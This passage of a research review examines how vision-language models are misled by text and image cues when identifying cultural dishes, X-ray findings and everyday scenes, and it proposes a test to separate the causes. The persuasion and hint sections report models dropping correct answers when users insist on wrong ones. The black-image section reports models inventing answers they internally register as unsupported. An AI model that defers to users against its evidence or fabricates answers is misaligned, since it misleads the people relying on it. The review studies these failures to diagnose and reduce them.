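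Editing may still account for some of the 14 points. The team instructed the editor to show the food from above in the white-background images, but to rotate it to the angle a diner would see and add shadows in the street and landmark images. The two sets therefore differ in viewpoint as well as background. The team also tested neutral distractors such as an apple and a teddy bear, but these control for the second food, not for a whole new scene.

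Two of the ten models also have suspicious results. Qwen3-VL 8B named none of the foods shown in front of landmarks and the 32B version named 0.3%, though they named about 7% and 9% of those shown in front of streets. Landmarks did not cause a similar drop when the picture included a second food. A fault in some of the runs is therefore more likely than a particular difficulty with landmarks, though correcting it would change the average drop by less than a percentage point.

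Some of the country labels are doubtful too. The published list puts khachapuri, a Georgian cheese bread, under Sudan, and karaage, Japanese fried chicken, under Kenya. If the answer key accepts only the listed country, a model that answers "Georgia" for khachapuri is marked wrong in every condition. This may be one reason the scores are so low even on a white background.

### Inconsistent answers and real photographs

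Kim, Park and colleagues measured inconsistency with *entropy*, which is zero if a model always gives the same answer for a food and rises as its answers become more varied. For answers about the country, average entropy rose from 0.20 on white backgrounds to 2.19 with streets and landmarks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because each food has four pictures on white and 50 with scenes, and more pictures leave more room for different answers. Models that were already inconsistent about a food on its own usually changed their answers more when something was added, but models also sometimes abandoned answers that had been consistent.

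The team also collected 100 real photographs of two or more foods and marked the target food in each with a red box. The ten models' average accuracy in identifying the target's country was 69.4% when the photograph was cropped to show it alone, 76.3% when it appeared next to foods from the same country, and 60.9% when it appeared next to foods from a different country. The team takes this as confirmation that mixing foods from different countries causes problems for models in real photographs.

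For most of the models, the evidence is weaker than that. The published percentages are consistent with 115 foods in same-country photographs and 104 in mixed ones. With those numbers as weights, average accuracy in the full photographs is 69.0%, almost the same as for the cropped foods. The same-country photographs may therefore just contain easier foods. To rule this out, the team would have to report the cropped scores separately for the two groups. The two Qwen models are exceptions because their overall accuracy was clearly lower in the full photographs than on the cropped foods. The 8B version scored 73.1% on the cropped foods but 37.5% in mixed photographs.

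### Two prompts and one round of training

Kim, Park and colleagues tried three remedies on two small open models. The first was a prompt telling the model to focus on the target food, and the second asked it to reason step by step. The third was *fine-tuning*, which means further training on examples of the task, here 5,000 CultureMix images. The test used foods that were not in the training images. These are the results for one food with a street or landmark:

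| Remedy | Accuracy, Ovis2.5 9B | Entropy, Ovis2.5 9B | Accuracy, InternVL3 8B | Entropy, InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.65% | 3.34 | 2.14% | 3.77 |
| Focus on the food | 6.00% | 3.31 | 2.62% | 3.77 |
| Reason step by step | 6.62% | 3.60 | 2.65% | 3.97 |
| Fine-tuning | 8.59% | 2.52 | 4.16% | 2.76 |

Fine-tuning worked best, and only its gains were statistically significant. It nearly doubled InternVL3's accuracy but still left the model wrong about 96% of the time. Reasoning slightly raised accuracy but made the answers less consistent. In the new errors the team examined, reasoning had often strengthened the influence of the background.

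The training and test images contain different foods but may share the same 50 background scenes, so the models may have learned to ignore those particular scenes. Because each food appears with scenes from five continents, a model could also learn to ignore even helpful backgrounds, a shortcut like the one in WorldCuisines' training questions. A useful further test would pair new scenes with foods typical of the place shown.

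### Comparing image cues with text cues

The questions in these experiments are neutral, so the errors can't come from deference to a user's misleading statement. Models can also give too much weight to context that appears only in the image. A fix that teaches a model to ignore irrelevant remarks may therefore not stop it from being misled by a flag in the image.

The published results can't show whether text or image cues mislead models more. Misleading remarks in WorldCuisines reduced the number of GPT-4o's correct open-ended answers by 32%. Pasting a nearby country's flag into the image lowered GPT-4.1's score for item names from 57.2% to 40.8%, a relative fall of 29%. The similarity between these falls means little because the models, items, questions and scoring rules all differ. The cues also differ in strength, since a flag beside a dish is more informative about the dish than a remark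 about yesterday's lunch.

A fair comparison of text and image cues would use the same photograph and the same wrong country each time, with the cue in a sentence, in the picture or in both. It would also need versions with a correct cue. Lee and colleagues have compared text and image cues on chest X-rays, but nobody seems to have done so for dishes, clothes or instruments. CultureMix would be a convenient starting point because WorldCuisines already has questions with misleading remarks about some of the same foods.

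## Why text can outweigh the image

A model shown egg foo young may answer "chawanmushi" after a remark about a Japanese restaurant for one of three reasons. It may not recognise the dish, so a weak hint decides the answer. It may recognise the dish but give the text too much weight. Or it may recognise the dish and go along with the user anyway. The remedies are, respectively, more pictures of the dish in training, more practice with text that conflicts with the image, and less reward for agreeing with people. Most experiments that could distinguish these reasons use everyday photographs, documents or X-rays, so their results apply to cultural images only by inference.

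### What each cause predicts

The odds formula for weighing image against text can express all three causes. If the two dishes are equally common, taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum, and two extra terms describe how a model can go wrong:

log odds of the right name = image evidence + *w* × text evidence + *d*

The image evidence and the text evidence are the logarithms of the two likelihood ratios. The weight *w* is 1 if the model gives text its proper influence. The term *d* is any push towards the user's statement beyond its value as evidence, and should be zero.

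In the earlier example, the clear photograph was 200 times as probable for egg foo young, and the restaurant remark had a likelihood ratio of 1/3. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 5.3 and −1.1. With *w* at 1 and *d* at 0, they sum to 4.2, so the model should keep its answer. It would switch only if *w* rose above 4.8 or *d* fell below −4.2, with the other unchanged. The ambiguous photograph provides image evidence of only 0.4, which makes the sum −0.7, so even a model that weighs the evidence correctly switches.

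| | Weak recognition | Too much weight on text | Deference to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term at fault | Image evidence near 0 | *w* above 1 | *d* below 0 |
| Answer to the plain question | Often wrong or uncertain | Usually right | Usually right |
| Pictures on which answers flip | Mainly uncertain ones | Confidently recognised ones too | Confidently recognised ones too |
| Same false sentence from a document instead of the user | Same effect | Same effect | Weaker effect |
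| User insists without describing the picture | Small effect | Small effect | Large effect |

The causes can also act together. A model with little image evidence needs only a slightly excessive *w* to get the answer wrong.

### Matching, corrupted and irrelevant text

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models from 2024 on 5,500 questions about everyday photographs, documents, mathematical diagrams and web pages. They added one of three kinds of text to each question: a matching text that points to the right answer, a corrupted text that points to a wrong one, or an irrelevant text taken at random from Wikipedia. For the photographs, GPT-4o wrote the matching and corrupted texts as short descriptions of the picture. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors.

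The researchers also recorded what each model answered with only the image and with only the text. Where those two answers differed, they calculated a *text preference ratio*:

text preference ratio = answers that match the text-only answer ÷ answers that match either the text-only or the image-only answer

These are the results for corrupted text about everyday photographs:

| Model | Right with the image alone | Right with corrupted text added | Relative change | Text preference ratio |
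|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | +2% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | −10% | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | −41% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | −26% | 52% |
| Molmo 7B | 76.3% | 49.3% | −35% | 59% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | −48% | 68% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | −64% | 86% |

The ratio can understate the harm because it leaves out answers that match neither source. Qwen2-VL 7B had nearly the same ratio as GPT-4o, but its relative drop in accuracy was four times as large.

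LLaVA-NeXT 7B answered almost 80% of the questions correctly from the picture, yet it followed corrupted text in 86% of conflicts, so weak recognition can't explain why it followed the text. It followed matching text equally often, which means it barely distinguished true descriptions from false ones. This pattern fits a *w* well above 1.

Recognition still seems to matter for the stronger models. Across the four tasks, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet followed corrupted text more often the worse they did with the image alone:

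| Task | GPT-4o, right with the image | GPT-4o, text preference | Claude Sonnet, right with the image | Claude Sonnet, text preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand of a web page | 88.7% | 0.8% | 90.2% | 1.0% |
| Documents | 85.0% | 18.0% | 87.0% | 3.2% |
| Everyday photographs | 78.4% | 27.1% | 66.9% | 9.6% |
| Mathematical diagrams | 58.9% | 49.0% | 56.3% | 29.1% |

The texts also differ between tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive. Deng and colleagues tested the idea more directly by sorting questions by how certain a model was when it had only the image or only the text. Models mostly gave the image's answer when they were certain about the image and uncertain about the text, and the text's answer in the reverse case. When they were uncertain about both, they often gave a third answer. By the odds standard, a sensible model should behave roughly this way. The result also implies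 that a model will follow a caption more readily for a nadaswaram than for a guitar, but the study did not compare familiar and unfamiliar objects in this way.

A false description of the picture is much stronger evidence than a remark about yesterday's lunch at a restaurant. The figures for corrupted text are therefore a poor guide to how much such a remark would change the same models' answers.

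### Text position and training data

Three further factors changed how much the models relied on text. Phi-3.5 followed the text more often when it came before the image than after. A passage that shared words with the question had more influence than a random one, even when it didn't describe the picture. Larger LLaVA-NeXT models followed corrupted text less often, though the 34B version still did so in two thirds of cases where text and image conflicted. If the effect of position holds for cultural images, a wrong caption would mislead a model more when placed before a photograph of egg foo young than after it.

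Deng and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in training, because VLMs learn from far more text than images. They support this with a mathematical bound. Let *N* be the number of text-only training examples and *M* the number with images. The bound on a model's expected error for inputs with images includes this term:

*N* / (*N* + *M*) × cross-modal error

The cross-modal error reflects how poorly learning from one kind of data carries over to the other. For text-only inputs, the fraction is *M* / (*N* + *M*) instead. With nine text-only examples for every example with an image, the fraction is 0.9 for inputs with images and 0.1 for text-only inputs.

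The bound shows how an imbalance could favour text, but it gives only an upper limit on the error, not its actual size. It also treats all training data as one pool, whereas a typical VLM starts from a finished language model and learns about images later. The same reasoning suggests that text would outweigh images most for subjects with the fewest pictures relative to writing, which may include many regional dishes and garments. This is a guess, because the bound does not cover particular subjects.

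### Text that points to one wrong answer

Text that contradicts a picture may favour one of the wrong answers or suggest none of the available answers. Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *When Helpful Text Hurts*, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. One question asks what some boys are doing in the sand, and the options are building castles (the right answer), tunnelling, fighting and eating. The text that favours a wrong option describes two boys wrestling and shoving each other, without using the word "fighting".

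These are the average scores of six open models from the Qwen and InternVL families:

| Added text | Everyday photographs | Science questions | Film scenes | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 84% | 68% | 71% |
| Supports the right option | 92% | 97% | 82% | 78% |
| Unrelated | 85% | 84% | 68% | 71% |
| Contradicts the picture but favours no option | 85% | 84% | 68% | 71% |
| Describes one wrong option | 64% | 45% | 48% | 61% |

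Only the text that described a wrong option did serious damage. The largest fall was 54.0 points, for InternVL3.5 8B on science questions. (The paper's abstract gives 53.1, which is the figure for the 4B version.)

Text length may explain some of the contrast. On the science questions, the texts that described a wrong option averaged 53 tokens, while the texts that contradicted the picture without favouring an option averaged 6. The researchers matched the harmful texts in length only to the supportive ones. But length alone can't be the cause, because unrelated passages of about 25 tokens did no harm.

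Models with better recognition could still be misled by added text. Without added text, Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 81.3% on science questions and the 3B version scored 73.1%. When the added text favoured a wrong option, the 7B model fell to 37.3% and the 3B model to 49.3%. Le and colleagues suggest that larger models may absorb plausible text more readily.

If the pattern also holds for the dish questions in WorldCuisines, most of the harm in the multiple-choice results should come from questions that list an option matching the remark, as the egg foo young question does. Winata and colleagues could check this by separating their existing results for those questions from the rest.

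### Misleading notes and misleading X-rays

VLMs read chest X-rays badly, as they do rare cultural images. Lee and colleagues asked ten models to choose among 12 findings for each of 240 X-rays. With the X-ray alone, accuracy ranged from 8.3% to 35.8%. Llama 3.2 11B had the lowest score, which is what random guessing would produce.

The misleading text was a rewritten reason for the examination, earlier report or preliminary note. The misleading images were an earlier X-ray from a different patient or an arrow pointing at the wrong place. On average, each kind of text changed between 46% and 78% of the answers that had been right, and each kind of image changed between 36% and 62%. After misleading text, 74.6% of the changed answers named the implied diagnosis, compared with 17.6% after misleading images. The percentage was higher for text than for images in every model. If the changed answers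 were spread evenly over the 11 wrong findings, 9% would match the implied diagnosis.

The gap may depend on how clearly the cue names an answer. A note can mention pneumonia, but an arrow only marks a spot, and a model that can't read X-rays won't recognize pneumonia in another patient's film. The researchers did not test whether the misleading images alone conveyed the intended diagnosis. In the experiments with food and clothing, a national flag, which is easy to recognize, had a much stronger effect.

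Even accurate context made models abandon a right answer 28.8% of the time on average. Many of those answers were probably lucky guesses that any change to the prompt would have changed. Relying on accurate notes also helped GPT-5.5, which scored 30.4% with the X-ray alone and 70.8% with an accurate preliminary note. Similarly, a model that recognises few Ethiopian dishes can benefit from relying on an Ethiopian user who names one correctly.

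### When the user insists

In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) kept only questions that all 11 of their models answered correctly, to rule out weak recognition as an explanation. This left 920 multiple-choice questions about general photographs, which they call CONTEXT-VQA. They then sent the models a message supporting the wrong option that the models had found most plausible. Some messages contained only repeated assertions that this option was right, while others contained invented visual details supporting it, claims of professional expertise or emotional language.

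This is the accuracy after one message, starting from 100%:

| Model | Average | False reasoning | Repetition | Emotional language | Claimed expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6% | 90.7% | 62.3% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 79.6% | 26.4% | 87.4% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.4% | 42.6% | 81.8% | 73.9% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.4% | 10.5% | 59.3% | 23.3% | 16.6% |
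| GPT-4o mini | 16.3% | 14.0% | 16.9% | 17.5% | 16.7% |
| All 11 models | 51.7% | 43.5% | 50.9% | 61.5% | 51.3% |

The average fall of 48.3 points can't come from failure to answer the plain question, and the models weren't merely unsure at the start. InternVL3 8B began with over 99% confidence in the right answer on most of the questions it got right throughout, yet its confidence dropped on many of them.

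The results point to different causes in different models. GPT-4o lost 74% of its right answers to repetition, which contains no description of the picture, and only 20% to false reasoning. This could be deference to the user or, more simply, GPT-4o could have treated "the answer should be sitting" as an instruction about what to write. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL 7B lost far more answers to invented details than to repetition, which is consistent with giving text too much weight.

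The study lacks a neutral follow-up, such as asking the model to answer the question again, so it can't show how many answers would have changed without persuasion. The models also ran without step-by-step reasoning. Later rounds of persuasion lowered the scores further, but Zhang and colleagues stopped testing a question once the model had got it wrong, so scores could only fall or stay the same.

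### Right and wrong hints

Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025), in *PENDULUM*, gave models both kinds of hint. For a picture of a dog, the user says "I see a dog there" or "I see a wolf there", or gives no hint. The 2,003 questions cover six kinds of picture, including camouflaged objects and visual puzzles. These are the results for two of the five models:

| Pictures | Qwen-VL-Max: no hint | Right hint | Wrong hint | Gemini 2.5 Pro: no hint | Right hint | Wrong hint |
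|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 43% | 100% | 3% | 61% | 98% | 34% |
| Camouflaged objects | 48% | 57% | 43% | 69% | 70% | 69% |
| Confusing perspectives | 56% | 66% | 54% | 70% | 69% | 69% |
| Existing datasets | 69% | 90% | 45% | 70% | 89% | 62% |
| The team's own photographs | 73% | 80% | 59% | 74% | 81% | 74% |
| Written words | 79% | 82% | 77% | 82% | 85% | 83% |

On puzzles, Qwen-VL-Max gave the answer the user suggested almost every time, right or wrong. That was reasonable when it could not solve the puzzle itself, but a wrong hint also made it fail nearly all of the 43% of puzzles it had solved without a hint.

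Camouflaged objects were almost as hard for Qwen-VL-Max as puzzles, but hints changed its score on them far less, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the effect of hints. One possibility is that a model has low confidence when it fails to solve a puzzle but high confidence when it misidentifies a camouflaged object. If so, how much text sways a model depends more on its confidence than on its accuracy. A model that confidently mistakes injera for a pancake could then keep its answer even when a user correctly calls it injera.

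GPT-5's published scores are identical with wrong hints and without hints in all six categories. But Rahman and colleagues report elsewhere that wrong hints turned 5% of its answers from right to wrong. For the scores to stay the same, equally many answers would have had to change from wrong to right in every category. This is unlikely, so the table may contain a copying error. For the other four models, the same figures imply right-to-wrong rates of 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 25% for Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen-VL-Max, and 48% for Janus-Pro 7B.

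All the hints come from the user, so these results can't separate deference to the user from reliance on text in general. GPT-4o's scores allow a rough comparison. They fell by a tenth when Deng and colleagues added false descriptions without a named source, and by almost three quarters when a user insisted on a wrong answer. The two experiments used different questions, and only the first included a warning that the text might be wrong.

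### Answers about a black picture

Deference in the strict sense requires that the model has the right answer internally and gives the user's instead. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, come closest to testing the internal part, though their experiment involves no user pressure. They replaced 1,000 pictures with black ones and put the original questions to nine open models. For each answer, they checked three things:

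1. whether statements such as "the image is completely black" became more probable;
2. whether the probabilities of the words in the answer changed;
3. whether the model invented an answer or said that it could not see anything.

In 28.1% of cases, the black picture had both effects on the probabilities but the model still invented an answer, which Hong and Quan call "visual sycophancy". In 47.8% of cases, the model declined to answer or pointed out the problem. Earlier versions of the paper reported a visual sycophancy rate of 75.9%, because the scoring rule counted many refusals as invented answers. The current version withdraws the claim that visual sycophancy is the dominant failure.

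A simple classifier could tell from the models' internal states, with at least 99% accuracy, whether the picture was black. The states therefore contained information about whether the image was missing, but not necessarily the right answer to any question. The classifier's success also doesn't prove that the models used this information. Hong and Quan cite concurrent work in which researchers could often read the right answer from a model's middle layers when its output was wrong, but altering that signal did not change the output.

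The failure rate varies widely between models. Pixtral 12B invented an answer to 91.0% of all the questions paired with black pictures, Qwen2.5-VL 7B to 45.8% and Qwen3-VL 32B to 1.1%. Hong and Quan suspect that changes in the last stages of training explain the improvement in the newer Qwen models, but they could not isolate the cause.

In the newspaper and magazine questions, models often gave the position of an object that they correctly called absent when asked directly. This is behavioural evidence that a model's answers don't always match what it can report. Researchers could repeat the test with injera and ugali without looking inside the model.

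### Whether the model recognises the item

Studies of cultural images disagree about whether pictures are harder for models to use than names. Zeng and colleagues found that the models they tested matched dishes to Chinese regional cuisines more accurately from the name than from the picture, as we would expect if the models had trouble recognizing the dishes. Part of the gap could come from dish names that contain a place, such as Yangzhou fried rice, if the test includes them.

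In contrast, the models Tan and colleagues tested did better with a picture. The questions ask which of four regions a food, sport or custom belongs to. One version names the item, and the other shows a picture and replaces the name with words such as "this food". GPT-4o scored 63.4% with the name and 92.0% with the picture. The gain was larger for some less familiar places, at 20 points for North Korea and 27 for Ethiopia, compared with 3 for the United States.

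Those pictures may show more than the item. An image generator drew them from prompts that included the region, so it could add typical buildings, clothes or tableware. A model could then identify the region from the background without recognising the food. Models' scores on the generated pictures and on real ones that people had selected differed by only 1.7 points, but real photographs can contain such clues too.

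Models also drew on partly different knowledge in the two versions. On average, they answered 42% of the questions correctly in both versions, 28% only with the picture and 10% only with the name.

In *MMA-ASIA*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built text, picture and spoken questions about eight Asian countries. They report that models do best on text-only questions, then on picture questions, then on spoken ones. However, the text-only questions are a separate set on different subjects, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of the picture. The better comparison in their data is between each picture question and a version that puts its content into words and keeps the same answer options.

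Qwen and Gemini models scored higher for several countries when an English question was spoken in a local accent. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the accent provides useful context by hinting at the culture in question, much as a true remark about the country would.

The clearest evidence of weak recognition is still Nikandrou and colleagues' work on knowledge editing, in which models could describe many cultural concepts that they failed to name in pictures. None of these studies checked whether the pictures a model fails to recognise are also the ones where misleading text changes its answer.

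### Warnings, retraining and steering

Researchers have tried several remedies on general images and X-rays:

| Remedy | With misleading text | With accurate text |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to focus on the image (Deng and colleagues) | LLaVA-NeXT 7B: 28.7% to 34.3% right; Qwen2-VL 7B: 50.8% to 54.8% | Almost no change |
| Fine-tuning (Deng and colleagues) | LLaVA-NeXT 7B: 28.7% to 71.3% right; Qwen2-VL 7B: 50.8% to 82.7% | 92.3% to 87.6%; 92.8% to 87.0% |
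| Warning to examine the image (Zhang and colleagues) | Four commercial models gained 4 to 9 points | Not tested |
| Instruction to prefer the image in a conflict (Lee and colleagues) | GPT-5.5's flip rate after misleading notes: 77% to 41% | Not tested |
| Steering (Le and colleagues) | Average gain of 7.0 points | Average loss of 1.3 points |

The wording of an instruction matters. Lee and colleagues also told GPT-5.5 that the current X-ray was the primary evidence, but this had no clear effect. Telling it what to do when the X-ray and the notes disagreed worked much better. They tested only 73 X-rays and did not check whether the model also stopped using accurate notes. For cultural images, a rule to prefer the picture would be harmful whenever the user recognizes a dish that the model doesn't.

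Deng and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 1,000 examples, divided equally among text-only questions, plain picture questions, and picture questions with matching, corrupted or irrelevant text. After this training, corrupted text lowered Qwen2-VL 7B's score by 1.5 points instead of 35, and matching text raised it by 3 points instead of 7. Models trained without the text-only examples tended to reject text indiscriminately. The training also helped with documents and web pages but only slightly with mathematical diagrams, so it is uncertain how well it would transfer to regional dishes and rituals.

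In Deng and colleagues' tests on everyday photographs, fine-tuning produced a large gain only when the text was corrupted. Both models scored slightly lower after fine-tuning when given only the image. Le and colleagues object that fine-tuning may just make a model better at everything, but these scores contradict their statement that it improved Deng and colleagues' results in every condition.

Their own remedy alters the model's internal states while it answers, without changing its parameters. It finds the parts of the image most relevant to the question and shifts the representation of the text slightly towards them. This raises scores by 7 points on average, about a third of the drop caused by the misleading text.

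Retraining can also make a model invent answers more often. Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B to prefer the answers it had given with the real picture over those it had given with a black one. Afterwards, it invented answers for 99.7% of black pictures, up from 45.8% before the training. They conclude that the model had memorised the preferred answers without learning to use the image.

### A test that would separate the causes

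A test on cultural images could use pictures of paired items, such as egg foo young and chawanmushi, and first ask the model to name each item without any added text. The researchers would record the model's confidence in the right name and whether it can describe the item when given only that name. They would then add the same false statement as a guidebook caption, as the user's own belief, and as insistence with no support. Each form would also need a true version, and a neutral request to answer again would show how often answers change when no new claim is added.

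The key measurement is how often the model abandons the right name when the guidebook or the user makes the statement, compared among pictures with the same initial confidence. For example, some pictures may start with at least 95% confidence in the right name. If the model almost never changes its answer on these pictures but often does on uncertain ones, weak recognition is the main cause. If it changes its answer on 40% of these high-confidence pictures whether the statement comes from the guidebook or the user, it gives text too much weight. If it changes its answer on 5% of them for the guidebook and 40% for the user, it defers to the user.

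That last comparison is fair only if the guidebook and the user are equally likely to be right. Someone who grew up eating a dish deserves more weight than a tourist, and perhaps more than the guidebook. So the prompts would have to state how reliable each source is and include some users who know the dish well.
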